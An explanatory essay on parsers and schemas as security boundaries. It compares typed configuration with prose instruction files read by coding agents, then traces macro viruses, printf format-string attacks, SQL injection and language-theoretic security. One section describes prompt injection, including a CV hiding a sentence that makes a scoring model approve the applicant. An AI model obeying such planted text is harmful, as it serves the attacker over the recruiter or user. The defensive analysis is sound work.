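# Losing the parser as a security boundary when language models read configuration

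## What a parser guarantees about a configuration file

A configuration file is a text file that holds a program's settings, such as a web server's network address or a game's screen resolution. People can edit it to change how the program behaves without changing its code. Programs have conventionally read these files through a parser, which is code that accepts or rejects raw input by fixed rules and turns accepted input into a structure the program can use. In the 2020s, programming assistants that run on language models, the technology behind chatbots, began taking some of their settings from files of ordinary English prose. No parser checks what the prose means before the assistant acts on it. This matters for security because a parser also limits the damage that a mistaken or hostile file can do.

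### A file with 48 meanings

Take a small program that deploys a website, meaning that it copies each new version onto the servers that run it. The program has three settings. `retries` is the number of times it tries again after a failed copy, from 0 to 5. `region` is the location of the servers, with four choices. `verbose` turns detailed logging on or off. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, the file could look like this:

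```
{ "retries": 3, "region": "eu-west", "verbose": false }
```

The parser first splits the text into pieces such as brackets, names, numbers and punctuation. It then checks the order of the pieces against a grammar. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets out the grammar for JSON in a few pages. A colon must follow each name, a comma must separate settings, and a missing bracket is an error. If the text passes, the parser builds a structure in memory that maps each name to its value, such as `retries` to 3. Each value has a type, which determines what code can do with it. The value 3 is a number, `eu-west` is a string (a piece of text), and `false` is a boolean (either true or false).

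JSON's grammar has no rules about deployment, and a file in which `retries` is "banana" is flawless JSON. Ruling it out takes a schema, a machine-checkable statement of which fields an input may have and which values each may take. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe a schema as a grammar in its own right. It picks out a set of JSON values, and a validator accepts every input inside the set and rejects every input outside it. A schema for the deployment file needs only a few lines:

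```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "retries": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5 },
    "region":  { "enum": ["us-east", "us-west", "eu-west", "ap-south"] },
    "verbose": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["retries", "region", "verbose"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `enum` restricts a field to the listed values, `required` makes all three fields compulsory, and the last line forbids any other fields. Six values of `retries`, four of `region` and two of `verbose` give 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 valid meanings.

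Far more than 48 texts are valid, because JSON permits extra spaces and lets the fields appear in any order. But Dusseault and colleagues require a validator to give equivalent inputs the same result, so these texts have only 48 distinct meanings. An engineer can run the deployment program on all 48 in an afternoon, which tests every combination of settings, though not every state the network might be in. Omitting the schema's `required` line would raise the count to 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, because each field could also be absent.

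### When a bad file arrives

Suppose a file sets `retries` to 900. The value passes the type check because it is an integer, but it fails the `maximum` check. The validator reports an error, and the program stops before contacting any server.

Many programs instead check each setting only when they need it. Such a program would start copying files to `eu-west` and detect the 900 only after the first failed copy, with the deployment half done. In *Parse, don't validate* (2019), Alexis King argues for splitting a program into parsing and execution phases, so that bad input can cause a failure only during parsing, when there is nothing to undo.

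King defines a parser more broadly than usual, as any function that turns less-structured input into more-structured output and has some way to fail. On this view, parsing differs from mere checking because it preserves the result of the check in the type. King's example is a program that reads a list of directories from its configuration and checks that the list is not empty. If the program then passes on an ordinary list, later code has to check again or trust that the check was done. Passing on a value of the type "non-empty list" avoids this, because such a value cannot be empty. For `retries`, the matching type would hold only the numbers 0 to 5. King concedes that number ranges are often impractical to build directly into a type, and suggests a type whose values can come only from one checking function. Either type would prevent an out-of-range value such as 900 from reaching the code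 that does the retrying.

Suppose the file has valid values for all three settings and an extra field, `"notify": "all-staff"`. The schema above rejects it only because the schema's last line forbids extra fields, which JSON Schema permits by default. The standard JSON parser in Go, a language widely used for server software, also accepts unknown fields by default, according to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025).

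A program that ignores unknown fields does nothing with `notify`, which it has no code for, but it also ignores misspelt versions of the fields it does use. Kubernetes (2023), the project behind a widely used system for running software across many servers, gives an example from its own deployment files, where the field `replicas` sets how many copies of a program should run. In early versions, a user who wanted 1,000 copies but typed `replica` got no error message. The system ignored the unknown field, found no `replicas`, and reset the number to 1, which could take a busy service offline.

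Kubernetes servers now offer three settings for this check. Strict rejects a file that fails, Warn accepts it with a warning, and Ignore skips the check. The default is Warn, although the project's standard command-line tool specifies Strict. *KEP-2885* (2021), the feature's design document, explains that a strict default would have broken existing programs that sent files with stray fields. Many other parsers are probably lenient for similar reasons.

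### Rejection, bounded effects, agreed reading

A good parser and schema guarantee three things. They reject invalid input before the program acts on it, limit accepted input to a bounded set of effects, and ensure that every program that accepts the file interprets it the same way.

Parsers also fail in practice in these places. In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) sorted ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 by root cause. In some, the parser accepted invalid input. In others, the input was valid but the program mishandled it, and in the rest, two parsers read the same input differently. Each kind of fault matches the loss of one guarantee, though ten cases from one summer cannot show how common each kind is.

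Whether a malformed file is rejected depends more on the parser than on the format. Bray's JSON standard requires a parser to accept every text that fits the grammar, but also allows it to accept texts that don't. A parser that silently repairs a missing bracket can therefore still conform to the standard.

The bound on effects comes partly from the format and partly from the program. Bray notes that JSON borrows its syntax from the programming language JavaScript but leaves out assignment and invocation, so a JSON file has no means of changing a variable or calling a function. The deployment program's own code does the rest. It uses `retries` to limit a loop, `region` to look up an address and `verbose` to switch the log, and no value in the file can make it do anything else. (A schema can give this away again with a field whose value is itself a command to run.)

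The bound also assumes that the code handles every valid input. Ali and colleagues describe a correctly formatted image that certain Android phones could not handle. When the owner set it as the wallpaper, one pixel caused an overflow in the brightness calculation, and the phone restarted. It then loaded the wallpaper and hit the same overflow, and kept restarting until the owner started it in safe mode and deleted the image. No phone maker can test every possible image, but somebody can test all 48 deployment files, which is a large part of the case for keeping configuration small.

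Agreed reading is the easiest guarantee to overlook, because it can fail only when more than one program reads the file. Suppose a file sets `retries` twice, to 1 and then to 5. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives such a file "unpredictable": many parsers keep only the last value, some report an error, and some pass on both. If a review tool keeps the first value and the deployment program keeps the last, the tool approves one retry and the program performs five. A schema may not catch this, because a parser that drops one of the values does so before validation. Trail of Bits lists Go's standard JSON parser among those that keep the last value. That parser also ignores capitalisation, so `Retries` counts as `retries`. Its newer version does neither.

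Different versions of a format can give the same line different meanings. YAML is used instead of JSON in many deployment tools because it is easier to type. *Boolean Language-Independent Type for YAML™ Version 1.1* (Ben-Kiki, Evans and Ingerson, 2005) includes `yes` among the booleans, so the line `verbose: yes` sets `verbose` to true. YAML 1.2, released in 2009, narrowed the booleans to `true` and `false`, which made `yes` a string. A tool that follows the older rules therefore turns on detailed logging, while a tool that follows the newer rules and applies the schema rejects the file.

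Ali and colleagues discuss a case in which an attacker could exploit this kind of disagreement between parsers. An iPhone application carries a file that lists its entitlements, the protected functions it has permission to use. Apple's system had at least four parsers for that file's format, and they differed over where a malformed comment began and ended. An attacker could therefore write entitlements that one parser skipped as a comment and another took as real, and obtain permissions that nobody had granted.

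### What a parser never promised

A file can be valid under a parser that provides all three guarantees and still be false, unwise or harmful. If a company's contracts require it to keep customer data in Europe, a file with `us-east` breaks those contracts but passes every check. Dusseault and colleagues give the example of a schema for shop discounts that accepts anything above 0 and up to 100 percent, and they call a 100 percent discount a "valid (if extreme) value". The design document for Kubernetes's checks covers only mismatches between a file and its schema, and lists complete validation of an object's business logic as a non-goal.

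The check also does not depend on who wrote the file. Dusseault and colleagues allow a validation rule to depend only on the schema and the input. The same 48 files pass whether they come from the engineer in charge or from someone who stole the engineer's password.

### The same settings in prose

The deployment settings also fit into three sentences of English:

> Deploy to the eu-west region. If a deployment fails, retry it up to three times. Keep the logs short.

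A person or a language model could follow these instructions. A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Its developers fit that calculation to a vast amount of text. To produce a reply, software picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, one token at a time. The context is all the text the model is given at one step, joined into a single sequence of tokens.

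An agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools, such as a file editor or a command line. The model itself only produces text, so ordinary software called the harness runs the loop. The harness puts the user's request into the context, along with any instruction file, a prose file with a name such as AGENTS.md that the agent loads automatically and is meant to follow. The model then produces text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The harness carries out that call and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. In an agent, the three sentences above take the place of the JSON file.

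ASCII, the basic character set for English text, has 95 printable characters, so there are 95^500, or about 10^989, different texts of 500 characters. A JSON parser with the deployment schema would reject nearly all of them and assign each of the rest one of 48 meanings. A language model rejects none of them as ungrammatical, because any text can be converted into tokens and the model computes a next token for any sequence of tokens. The harness may reject a file that is too long, but that check doesn't depend on the file's contents. A capable model may well output an objection to gibberish, or to an instruction to retry nine hundred times, but the objection comes from the same calculation as all its other output. No fixed rule ensures that the objection will appear next time or that the agent will stop if it does.

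Now add one harmless sentence to the prose file:

> After a successful deployment, write a haiku about it in the release notes.

In the JSON file, this would have to be a new field, perhaps `"haiku": true`, which the schema's last line would reject. The prose file has no equivalent line, so nothing would reject the addition.

The deployment program contains no code for writing poems, so no value of `retries` will make it write one. The agent can write the haiku because it has a file editor, and it could write something else just as easily. When an agent reads the file, the file's possible effects are limited by what the agent's tools can do with the permissions the harness gives them. With an unrestricted command line, that is nearly everything the user's own account can do.

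The configuration also no longer has a single agreed reading. One model might add the haiku to an existing changelog, while another creates a new file for it. Harnesses commonly choose among the likely tokens partly at random, so even the same model may do different things on different runs. The original three sentences were already ambiguous. "Retry it up to three times" most naturally means three further attempts, but some readers will count three attempts in all, and nobody has defined what counts as a short log.

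People write instruction files in prose because it lets them ask for things the developers never foresaw. The owner of the project can ask for a haiku, for example, without waiting for a programmer to add a field. That freedom is also why the file's effects have no bound, so a design that restores the bound will have to remove some of the freedom.

### Who wrote the text, and what it can cause

An agent that obeys the haiku sentence is doing its job if the owner added it, but the same mechanism works for sentences added by other people. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it depart from the task its user or operator set. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant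 hides a sentence in a CV that directs the model to approve the candidate. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV in one context, so the applicant's sentence can take effect as though the recruiter had written it. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system, only the chance to write something it will later process. David C attributes the weakness to the way models work, which is to predict the next token in a sequence without separating instructions from data.

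A parser and schema address only the question of what a configuration file can cause once a program has accepted it. That question is often confused with who wrote the file. Security engineers call text untrusted when someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or changed it, and passwords, file permissions and digital signatures help keep such text out.

A typed file still offers some protection after the defences around authorship have failed and an intruder can edit the deployment settings. In the JSON file, the intruder can choose among 48 meanings, all of which the owner could have listed beforehand. The worst may be a deployment to the wrong continent with five retries and very long logs, which could be expensive. In the prose file, the intruder can ask for anything the agent's tools allow, and the owner could not have listed every outcome.

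Knowing who wrote the text also doesn't settle what it can cause. An owner with every right to edit the instruction file may paste in a paragraph from a website without reading it closely, or write a sentence that the model interprets in a way the owner never intended. Without a schema, any firm limit on the consequences has to come from the software around the model. David C therefore recommends safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do, rather than relying on filters that try to keep malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, an agent that reads a file any stranger can edit would hold only a stranger's permissions while it works with that file.

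## How macros, format strings and database queries turned data into commands, from 1995

Ordinary programs ran instructions contained in strangers' text well before language models did. Three kinds of attack became notorious around the end of the 1990s. Word-processor documents carried viruses, text sent to a file server overwrote its memory, and text entered in web forms changed database queries. In each case, outside text reached a parser for a language that includes commands, and the parser correctly read the text as commands.

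### Documents that carried programs

A macro is a small program that automates work inside an application, such as reformatting every table in a report. Microsoft Word could store macros in the same file as the text. In 1995 people wrote them in WordBasic, a variant of the beginners' programming language Basic, and a harmless one fits on three lines:

```
Sub MAIN
  MsgBox "Good morning"
End Sub
```

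Most Word macros ran only when the user chose to run them, but Word ran a macro named AutoOpen whenever someone opened the document containing it. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Krukov, 1996) lists five macro names that Word ran automatically, for opening, closing or creating a document and for starting or quitting Word. If a macro had the same name as a built-in command, such as FileSave, Word ran the macro instead of the command.

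Word stored text and macros in separate parts of the file and did not confuse the two. Data still became code when a user opened a file to read it, because Word automatically ran any macro named AutoOpen. Gordon points out in *What a (Winword.)Concept* that Word did this without asking or alerting the user. Word also had no privilege levels for macros, so a macro that arrived in a letter could permanently change how the application worked. The macro could also call Windows routines, which according to Krukov gave it access to all of the system's resources. Word checked a macro's syntax only while running it, so an error might not appear until part of the macro had already run.

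Joel McNamara wrote a macro virus for Word and another for Excel in December 1994 to demonstrate the danger, according to *Introduction to Macro Viruses*. In the summer of 1995, Concept became the first macro virus to spread among the public. Its AutoOpen macro checked whether the virus was already present and, if not, copied four macros into the template that Word bases new documents on. Because one of the four was named FileSaveAs, it ran whenever the user chose Save As, and it put the virus into the document being saved. Another, PayLoad, contained only the remark "That's enough to prove my point" and never ran.

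Viruses in documents took the industry by surprise. In September 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that Microsoft itself had been distributing the Concept virus on a CD-ROM it sent to hardware makers for testing Windows 95. Virus scanners had looked for infected programs, and documents did not count as programs. To find the macros in a document, scanner makers first had to work out Word's undocumented file format. Gordon suggested searching files for two short strings from the virus as a stopgap, but warned that a document *about* the virus could contain the same strings.

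For the longer term, Gordon proposed alerting users to any change in Word's global settings. Word 97's "Macro virus protection" option gave a broader warning, about any document that contained macros, and offered to open the document with them disabled.

Melissa spread despite this option in March 1999. According to CERT (1999), a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the virus arrived as a Word document attached to an email, usually from somebody the recipient knew. The email presented the attachment as a document the recipient had asked for. If the recipient opened it with macros enabled, the macro first lowered Word's security settings so that no warning would appear the next time. It then mailed the document to the first 50 entries in every address book it could read in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Melissa used existing features of Word and Outlook, and CERT knew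 of no new vulnerability that it exploited.

The first confirmed reports came on a Friday, and by Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. CERT (1999) added that one site had received 32,000 copies of the message in 45 minutes. CERT also wrote that a victim had to open the attachment and permit macros to run, but its figures do not separate people who clicked through the macro warning from those who had turned it off. Few users who saw the warning could judge whether to allow the macros, because they knew who seemed to have sent the document but had no practical way of knowing what its macros would do.

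That May, copies of Melissa began to arrive in Word documents that somebody had renamed with the extension .RTF. Scanners skipped .RTF files by default, since Rich Text Format has no macros, but Word could still run the macros inside these documents. The scanner treated the file as Rich Text while Word treated it as a Word document, and the same kind of mismatch let attackers invent entitlements on the iPhone.

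### Blocking macros by origin

In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in documents from the internet. Windows already attached a label called Mark of the Web to files from the internet, including browser downloads and email attachments. Before the change, a labelled document with macros opened with a warning and an "Enable content" button. The new warning has no such button, so a user who still wants the macros has to open the file's Properties window and tick a box marked Unblock.

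Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists, in order, the checks Office makes on a labelled file, none of which examines what the macros do. Office runs the macros if the file is in a folder that the user or an administrator has designated as trusted, or if a trusted publisher has digitally signed them. Otherwise it follows the organisation's policy. If there is no policy, it runs the macros only if the user enabled that same document before the change.

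Microsoft withdrew its default block on macros from the web after users complained, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported, and began blocking them again on 27 July 2022. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* put the delay since criminals first abused macros at 20 years, "actually, closer to 25". Many businesses depend on macros, which must be part of the reason for the delay. In its instructions, Microsoft tells administrators to find out which departments use macros before the block takes effect.

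Windows does not keep the Mark of the Web label on disks with the older FAT32 format, and files downloaded by the syncing program for OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, never receive it. The block applies only to Office on Windows.

### A print statement that writes to memory

In the programming language C, the usual way to print something is the function `printf`. Its first argument is a format string, which mixes ordinary text with directives that begin with a percent sign:

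```
printf("%s has %d messages", name, count);
```

In C's `printf`, `%s` means "print the next argument as text" and `%d` means "print the next argument as a whole number". To print text from a user, a programmer should write `printf("%s", user_text)`. Many wrote `printf(user_text)` instead, which nearly always prints the same thing and, according to an article excerpted by Linux Today, saves six bytes of typing.

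Suppose the user's text is "Upload 50% done". `printf("%s", text)` copies the text to the screen. `printf(text)` uses the text as the format string, so it parses `% d` as a directive to print a number (the space is a legal option). The programmer hasn't supplied a number, so `printf` prints whatever value is where the number would have been, followed by "one". The program has disclosed a small piece of its memory, even though no attacker was involved.

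This is possible because C gives `printf` neither the number nor the types of its arguments, so the function relies entirely on the format string for both. *FormatGuard* (Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, August 2001) explained how an attacker could exploit this. Each extra directive makes `printf` read further through memory, so a series of them can print values that the programmer never meant to print. A rarer directive, `%n`, writes the number of characters printed so far to a memory address that `printf` expects among its arguments. An attacker who controls the format string can influence both the number and the address, and so change almost any value in the program's memory. This often allowed the attacker to take over the program with a single message.

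*Patch to add __builtin_printf* (2000), a message to the GCC compiler's mailing list, showed that even a program's file name could carry formatting directives. The test program only printed its own name, which few programmers would have thought of as input, but it used that name as the format string. Once the file was renamed to include a directive, the program printed a row of meaningless bytes.

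Tymm Twillman found the first known format-string vulnerability in September 1999, while checking the source code of ProFTPD, a program for transferring files. It attracted little attention until June 2000, when somebody published an attack on WU-FTPD, another file-transfer program. Dozens more cases followed. In 2001, Cowan and colleagues wrote that format-string attacks had overtaken buffer overflows as the most common way to break into a computer remotely. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

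### Why the obvious repairs to printf failed

Cowan and colleagues rejected three direct repairs. Removing `%n`, which is part of the C standard, would break programs that use it. Requiring every format string to be a constant would break programs that choose one while running to display messages in different languages. Making `printf` count its arguments would require changing how C functions call each other, which would make it incompatible with existing software.

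FormatGuard counted the arguments in each call to `printf` when a program was compiled and passed the count to a safer `printf`, which stopped the program if the format string required more. In tests with real attacks on eight vulnerable programs, it stopped the attacks on six. One of the two failures was WU-FTPD, the program that had made format string vulnerabilities famous. Its developers had written their own version of `printf`, which FormatGuard did not cover.

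WU-FTPD also shows why people missed these bugs when reading code. In *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities*, Shankar, Talwar and colleagues (2001) traced the fault to a line of text that the program read from the network and passed to a function for sending replies, which later used it as a format string in a different source file. A search for `printf(user_text)` would not have found it. Their tool used types to label data and reported an error wherever text from an untrusted source could reach a format string. In testing, it found several bugs that the researchers had not known about. As with Alexis King's non-empty list, the label stays with the value, so the text is still marked as external in code far from where it was read.

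Most programmers settled on a simpler rule: write the format string as a constant and pass the user's text as an argument. Compilers help enforce it. The *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025), from the OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, recommends an option that makes the compiler refuse a call such as `printf(user_text)`. Three major versions of Linux, Arch, Fedora and Ubuntu, enforce that option for the software they distribute. The option catches only calls that have a variable format string and no further arguments, so a call with even one more argument gets past this check.

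### A login query built by joining strings

SQL is the language in which most programs send questions and commands to a database. Suppose a website asks for a name and a numeric PIN, and looks for a matching user. (A real site should store the PIN in scrambled form, but the query would have much the same shape.) The simplest way to write the query is to join pieces of text:

```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND pin = " + pin
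```

If Ada logs in with the PIN 4821, the database receives `SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'ada' AND pin = 4821`. Its parser turns this text into a parse tree, a structure that records which parts of the query belong together:

```
SELECT id FROM users
└─ WHERE
   └─ AND
      ├─ name = 'ada'
      └─ pin = 4821
```

If a customer called O'Brien tries to log in, the login fails with a syntax error. SQL uses the apostrophe to end a piece of text, so the database reads the name as `O` and then finds `Brien` where a keyword should be. As with the 50% upload, the database treats part of an innocent value as code.

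An attacker can do the same on purpose and keep the syntax valid. Say that the PIN field contains a number followed by the SQL word for "or" and a comparison that is always true. The website joins this text to the rest as before, and the database builds a different tree:

```
SELECT id FROM users
└─ WHERE
   └─ OR
      ├─ AND
      │  ├─ name = 'ada'
      │  └─ pin = 0
      └─ a comparison that is always true
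```

Every user in the table now satisfies the condition, so a website that treats any result as proof of identity will let the attacker in. The database's parser interprets the query correctly. The website had already lost the distinction between its own words and the visitor's when it joined them, before the query was parsed.

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998, was the first well-known public account of SQL injection. The researcher Jeff Forristal wrote it under the pseudonym rain.forest.puppy. The article described how Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one piece of text, so a visitor could complete the website's query and add an entire command of their own. SQL's comment marker could also make the database ignore whatever the website had placed after the visitor's text. According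 to the article, a colleague had reported all this to Microsoft, which said it was not a problem.

The attacker didn't need a password for the database, because the website had already logged in. In the article's sample code, the website used `sa`, the database administrator's account, so the added command ran with the administrator's authority. The command also passed through any firewall that let the website reach the database. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, February 2000) described using the technique on a real site, through a flaw in its discussion-forum software.

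### Why escaping kept failing

The natural first repair is escaping, which rewrites special characters so that the parser treats them as ordinary ones. In SQL, two apostrophes in a row inside quoted text stand for one apostrophe. A website that doubles each apostrophe in a name sends `'O''Brien'`, which lets a user named O'Brien log in.

One of the two Microsoft technologies that rain.forest.puppy examined doubled apostrophes automatically. The other, ASP, did not, so the same query could be safe on one page and open to attack on another. Doubling also protected only text. Numbers in SQL have no apostrophes around them, so an attack through a numeric field, such as the PIN above, doesn't need one. For numbers, the article recommended a separate check that the input contained only digits. A programmer who relied on escaping had to know which rule applied at each point in each query and follow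 it every time.

In an entry on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, Johannes Ullrich blamed SQL injection on missing validation of user input. Validation would stop the attack on the PIN field, which should contain only digits. It works less well for names, because a valid name such as O'Brien can contain an apostrophe. A website that rejects such names to protect its database turns away customers when it could repair the query instead.

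### Fixing the tree before the value arrives

A parameterised query avoids the question of which characters are dangerous. The program sends the text of the query with a placeholder for each value, and sends the values separately:

```
query:   SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND pin = ?
values:  name, pin
```

The database parses the query while the values are still missing, and gets this tree:

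```
SELECT id FROM users
└─ WHERE
   └─ AND
      ├─ name = [first value]
      └─ pin = [second value]
```

The database puts in the values only after it has parsed the query. If the second value is the attacker's text from before, all of it goes into the last line of the tree, and the word "or" inside it has no effect. The database may reject the text because it isn't a number, or compare it with Ada's PIN and find no match, but the text can't add a branch. The name O'Brien works without a doubled apostrophe.

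rain.forest.puppy already recommended a form of this in 1998. The article's preferred defence was to write the queries in advance as stored procedures, which are named routines kept in the database, and to pass the visitor's input to them as parameters. A stored procedure that joins its parameters into a new query would bring the problem back.

Placeholders also have a limit: they normally stand for values such as a PIN, not for table names, because the database can't finish parsing most queries without knowing which table they concern. The article gives the example of a file supplied with Microsoft's web server that used a visitor's text as the *name* of a new table. Where a visitor has to choose a table, the program can compare the input with a fixed list of permitted names and use the matching entry, much as `enum` restricts `region` to four choices in the deployment schema.

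### Separate channels or a test of origin

Constant format strings and parameterised queries apply the same fix in different languages. They keep the programmer's commands separate from the outsider's text, so nothing in the text can turn it into a command. As with the deployment schema, this protection doesn't depend on who wrote the text or on anyone recognising an attack. It restores the bound on the input's effects because the programmer decided what the command would do before the input existed.

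Word stored macros in a separate part of the file from the start, but this did not make them safe, because macros were meant to be programs and people wanted them to travel with the document. Microsoft could have kept macros out of documents altogether, as Rich Text Format does, but then an accounts department could no longer send out a spreadsheet that uses macros for its calculations. Office instead allows some macros from outside to run, based on their origin.

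A test of origin is weaker. It can admit an infected file, such as a colleague's document that arrives through OneDrive without a label. It also doesn't limit what a file can do once it passes. Microsoft warns administrators to control who can save files to trusted locations, because macros there run without the block. But an email attachment gets the label even if the recipient knows the sender, so the 2022 default would have blocked Melissa on a computer with ordinary settings.

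Programmers sometimes use both kinds of defence. The standard C library on Linux has an optional mode that stops a program when it meets `%n` in a format string held in writable memory, according to a message on the GCC mailing list (2007). Constant strings from the program's own code are normally in read-only memory, while text from the network has to go into writable memory, so the location is a rough sign of who wrote the format string. The check is a second line of defence for programs where somebody forgot to keep the channels apart.

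The instruction files that coding agents read are more like macros than PINs, because their owners want them to carry instructions. A web page or CV that an agent only has to summarise is closer to a PIN, but it is disputed whether prompt injection is similar enough to SQL injection to have the same kind of fix.

### A cure that programmers leave out

SQL injection remained common long after the fix was public. The Pwnie Awards, prizes for security research and security failures, credited rain.forest.puppy with discovering the technique and noted a surge in automated attacks, which had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

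SQL injection remains near the top of MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking by an American non-profit organisation. It placed second, up from third the year before. The ranking is based on the weaknesses behind 39,080 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Four of the SQL injection vulnerabilities were also in a catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used.

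The ranking doesn't record how each program built its queries. But a value that arrives after parsing cannot change the parse tree, so these flaws must be in queries where code still joined outside text to the command. The programmer may not have known about parameters, may have missed one query among hundreds, or may have needed a variable table name and used the visitor's input without checking it.

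Tools probably explain part of why SQL injection has persisted. A C compiler can detect and reject `printf(user_text)`, and a Linux distributor can turn that check on for thousands of programs at once. Most compilers treat a SQL query as ordinary text, so they accept a login query that joins user input directly into the string. That query can work in every test and still fail when a user signs up with an apostrophe in their name, such as O'Brien.

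## Treating input formats as formal languages, from 2011

A login page needs only a tiny part of SQL. In 2005, Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson proposed writing a grammar for just the queries an application should send and generating a parser from it. An injected "or" produces a query outside that grammar, so the parser rejects it before it reaches the database. Many programmers had instead filtered input with regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but SQL expressions can nest to any depth, and regular expressions cannot match unlimited nesting.

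In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues extended this approach to every kind of input. The approach became known as language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

### Recognise first, then act

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, such as all valid deployment files or all valid web addresses. A recogniser is code that determines whether a string belongs to the set, which is the accept-or-reject part of parsing. Under LangSec, programmers should define the input language precisely and run a recogniser over the whole input before any other code uses any part of it.

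*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) calls the opposite habit shotgun parsing. The programmer scatters input checks through the processing code and hopes that one of them will catch each bad input. A deployment program is a shotgun parser, for example, if it finds the 900 in `retries` only after a copy has failed.

To estimate how much damage such habits do, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They judged that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. They blamed shotgun parsing for 13 and code that tried to process invalid input or failed to reject it for another 11. Most of the 12 vulnerabilities they thought LangSec would not have prevented involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. Momot and colleagues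 were advocates of LangSec working from bug reports, and nobody rebuilt the library to test their estimate.

Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw from 2014, shows how much harm a program can do by failing to reject an invalid request. A computer could send OpenSSL a short message, state its length and ask for it back. If the stated length was greater than the real one, OpenSSL returned the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. OpenSSL could have detected the invalid request by comparing the two lengths first.

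### Programs made out of input

Sassaman and colleagues regard an exploit as a program written as input. Unexpected input puts the receiving software into unexpected states, and an attacker who learns what each fragment of the software does in those states can chain the fragments like instructions. Security researchers call this accidental computer a *weird machine*.

Format-string attacks on `printf` fit the description well. The attacker's string is the program, and its instructions are directives that the C library provides for formatting text.

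Some formats come with a machine for running programs, so the attacker doesn't have to improvise one. TrueType fonts, for example, contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters at different sizes. Momot and colleagues describe an attack in which a memory bug let one of these programs alter the operating system's kernel memory.

### Four levels of language

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages into levels according to the kind of rules needed to generate them. Each level also has a simplest type of machine that can recognise its languages. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing*, place common file formats in this hierarchy:

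| Level | Memory the recogniser needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Web addresses |
| Context-free | A fixed number of states and a stack | JSON |
| Context-sensitive | Memory in proportion to the input's length | PNG images |
| Unrestricted | Unlimited memory (a Turing machine) | PDF documents |

A finite-state machine reads one character at a time and stores only its current state. That is enough for a web address, but JSON's brackets can nest to any depth, and a fixed number of states cannot track unlimited nesting. A machine with a stack can, by adding each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removing it when the matching bracket arrives.

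A PNG image consists of blocks that each begin with their own length, and a stack is not enough to check that a number matches the amount of data after it. PDF documents can contain JavaScript programs. Software can check the syntax of these programs, but if a valid PDF is one whose programs run without error, no software can always tell whether a PDF is valid. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will finish. This is the halting problem in the title of the 2011 article.

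A schema can restrict a format to a simpler class of formal language. A finite-state machine cannot recognise JSON in general, but it can recognise valid deployment files if each field appears once and `retries` is a single digit, because these files have no nesting inside their outer brackets.

### When someone can prove that two parsers agree

If a review tool and a deployment program each have their own parser, and both parsers are finite-state machines, a computer can determine whether they accept exactly the same files. It tracks which pair of states the two machines are in as they read the same text. If one has 10 states and the other 12, there are at most 120 pairs, so the computer can check every pair that some text leads to. If only one machine accepts in some pair, the text that leads there is a file on which the parsers disagree. If there is no such pair, the parsers accept the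 same language.

With a stack, the list of combinations is infinite, because the stack can grow without limit. For *deterministic* context-free languages, such as JSON, the question is still decidable, meaning that some procedure always answers it correctly. A machine can recognize such a language without ever having more than one possible next move. Géraud Sénizergues found a procedure for comparing these languages, but Momot and colleagues call it "hardly practical for software developers".

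No procedure can decide whether any two context-free grammars are equivalent, because it would solve the halting problem. A program's finished run can be recorded as a text made of successive snapshots of its memory. For any program, a context-free grammar can generate exactly the texts that are *not* a correct record of a finished run, because each such text contains a mistake somewhere and the grammar has to capture only one mistake at a time. If the program never finishes, no correct record exists, so the grammar generates every possible text. If the program does finish, one text is missing. A procedure that could always tell whether this grammar is equivalent to one that generates every text could therefore tell whether the program finishes.

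Two parsers that accept the same files may still build different trees from them. Lucas and colleagues point out that a stricter comparison, which also requires identical trees, is surprisingly decidable for all context-free grammars. But this comparison applies to grammars, and most parsers are written by hand rather than generated from one. Even if the trees were identical, the two programs could still take different values from the file that sets `retries` twice.

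### Minimal power and equivalent parsers

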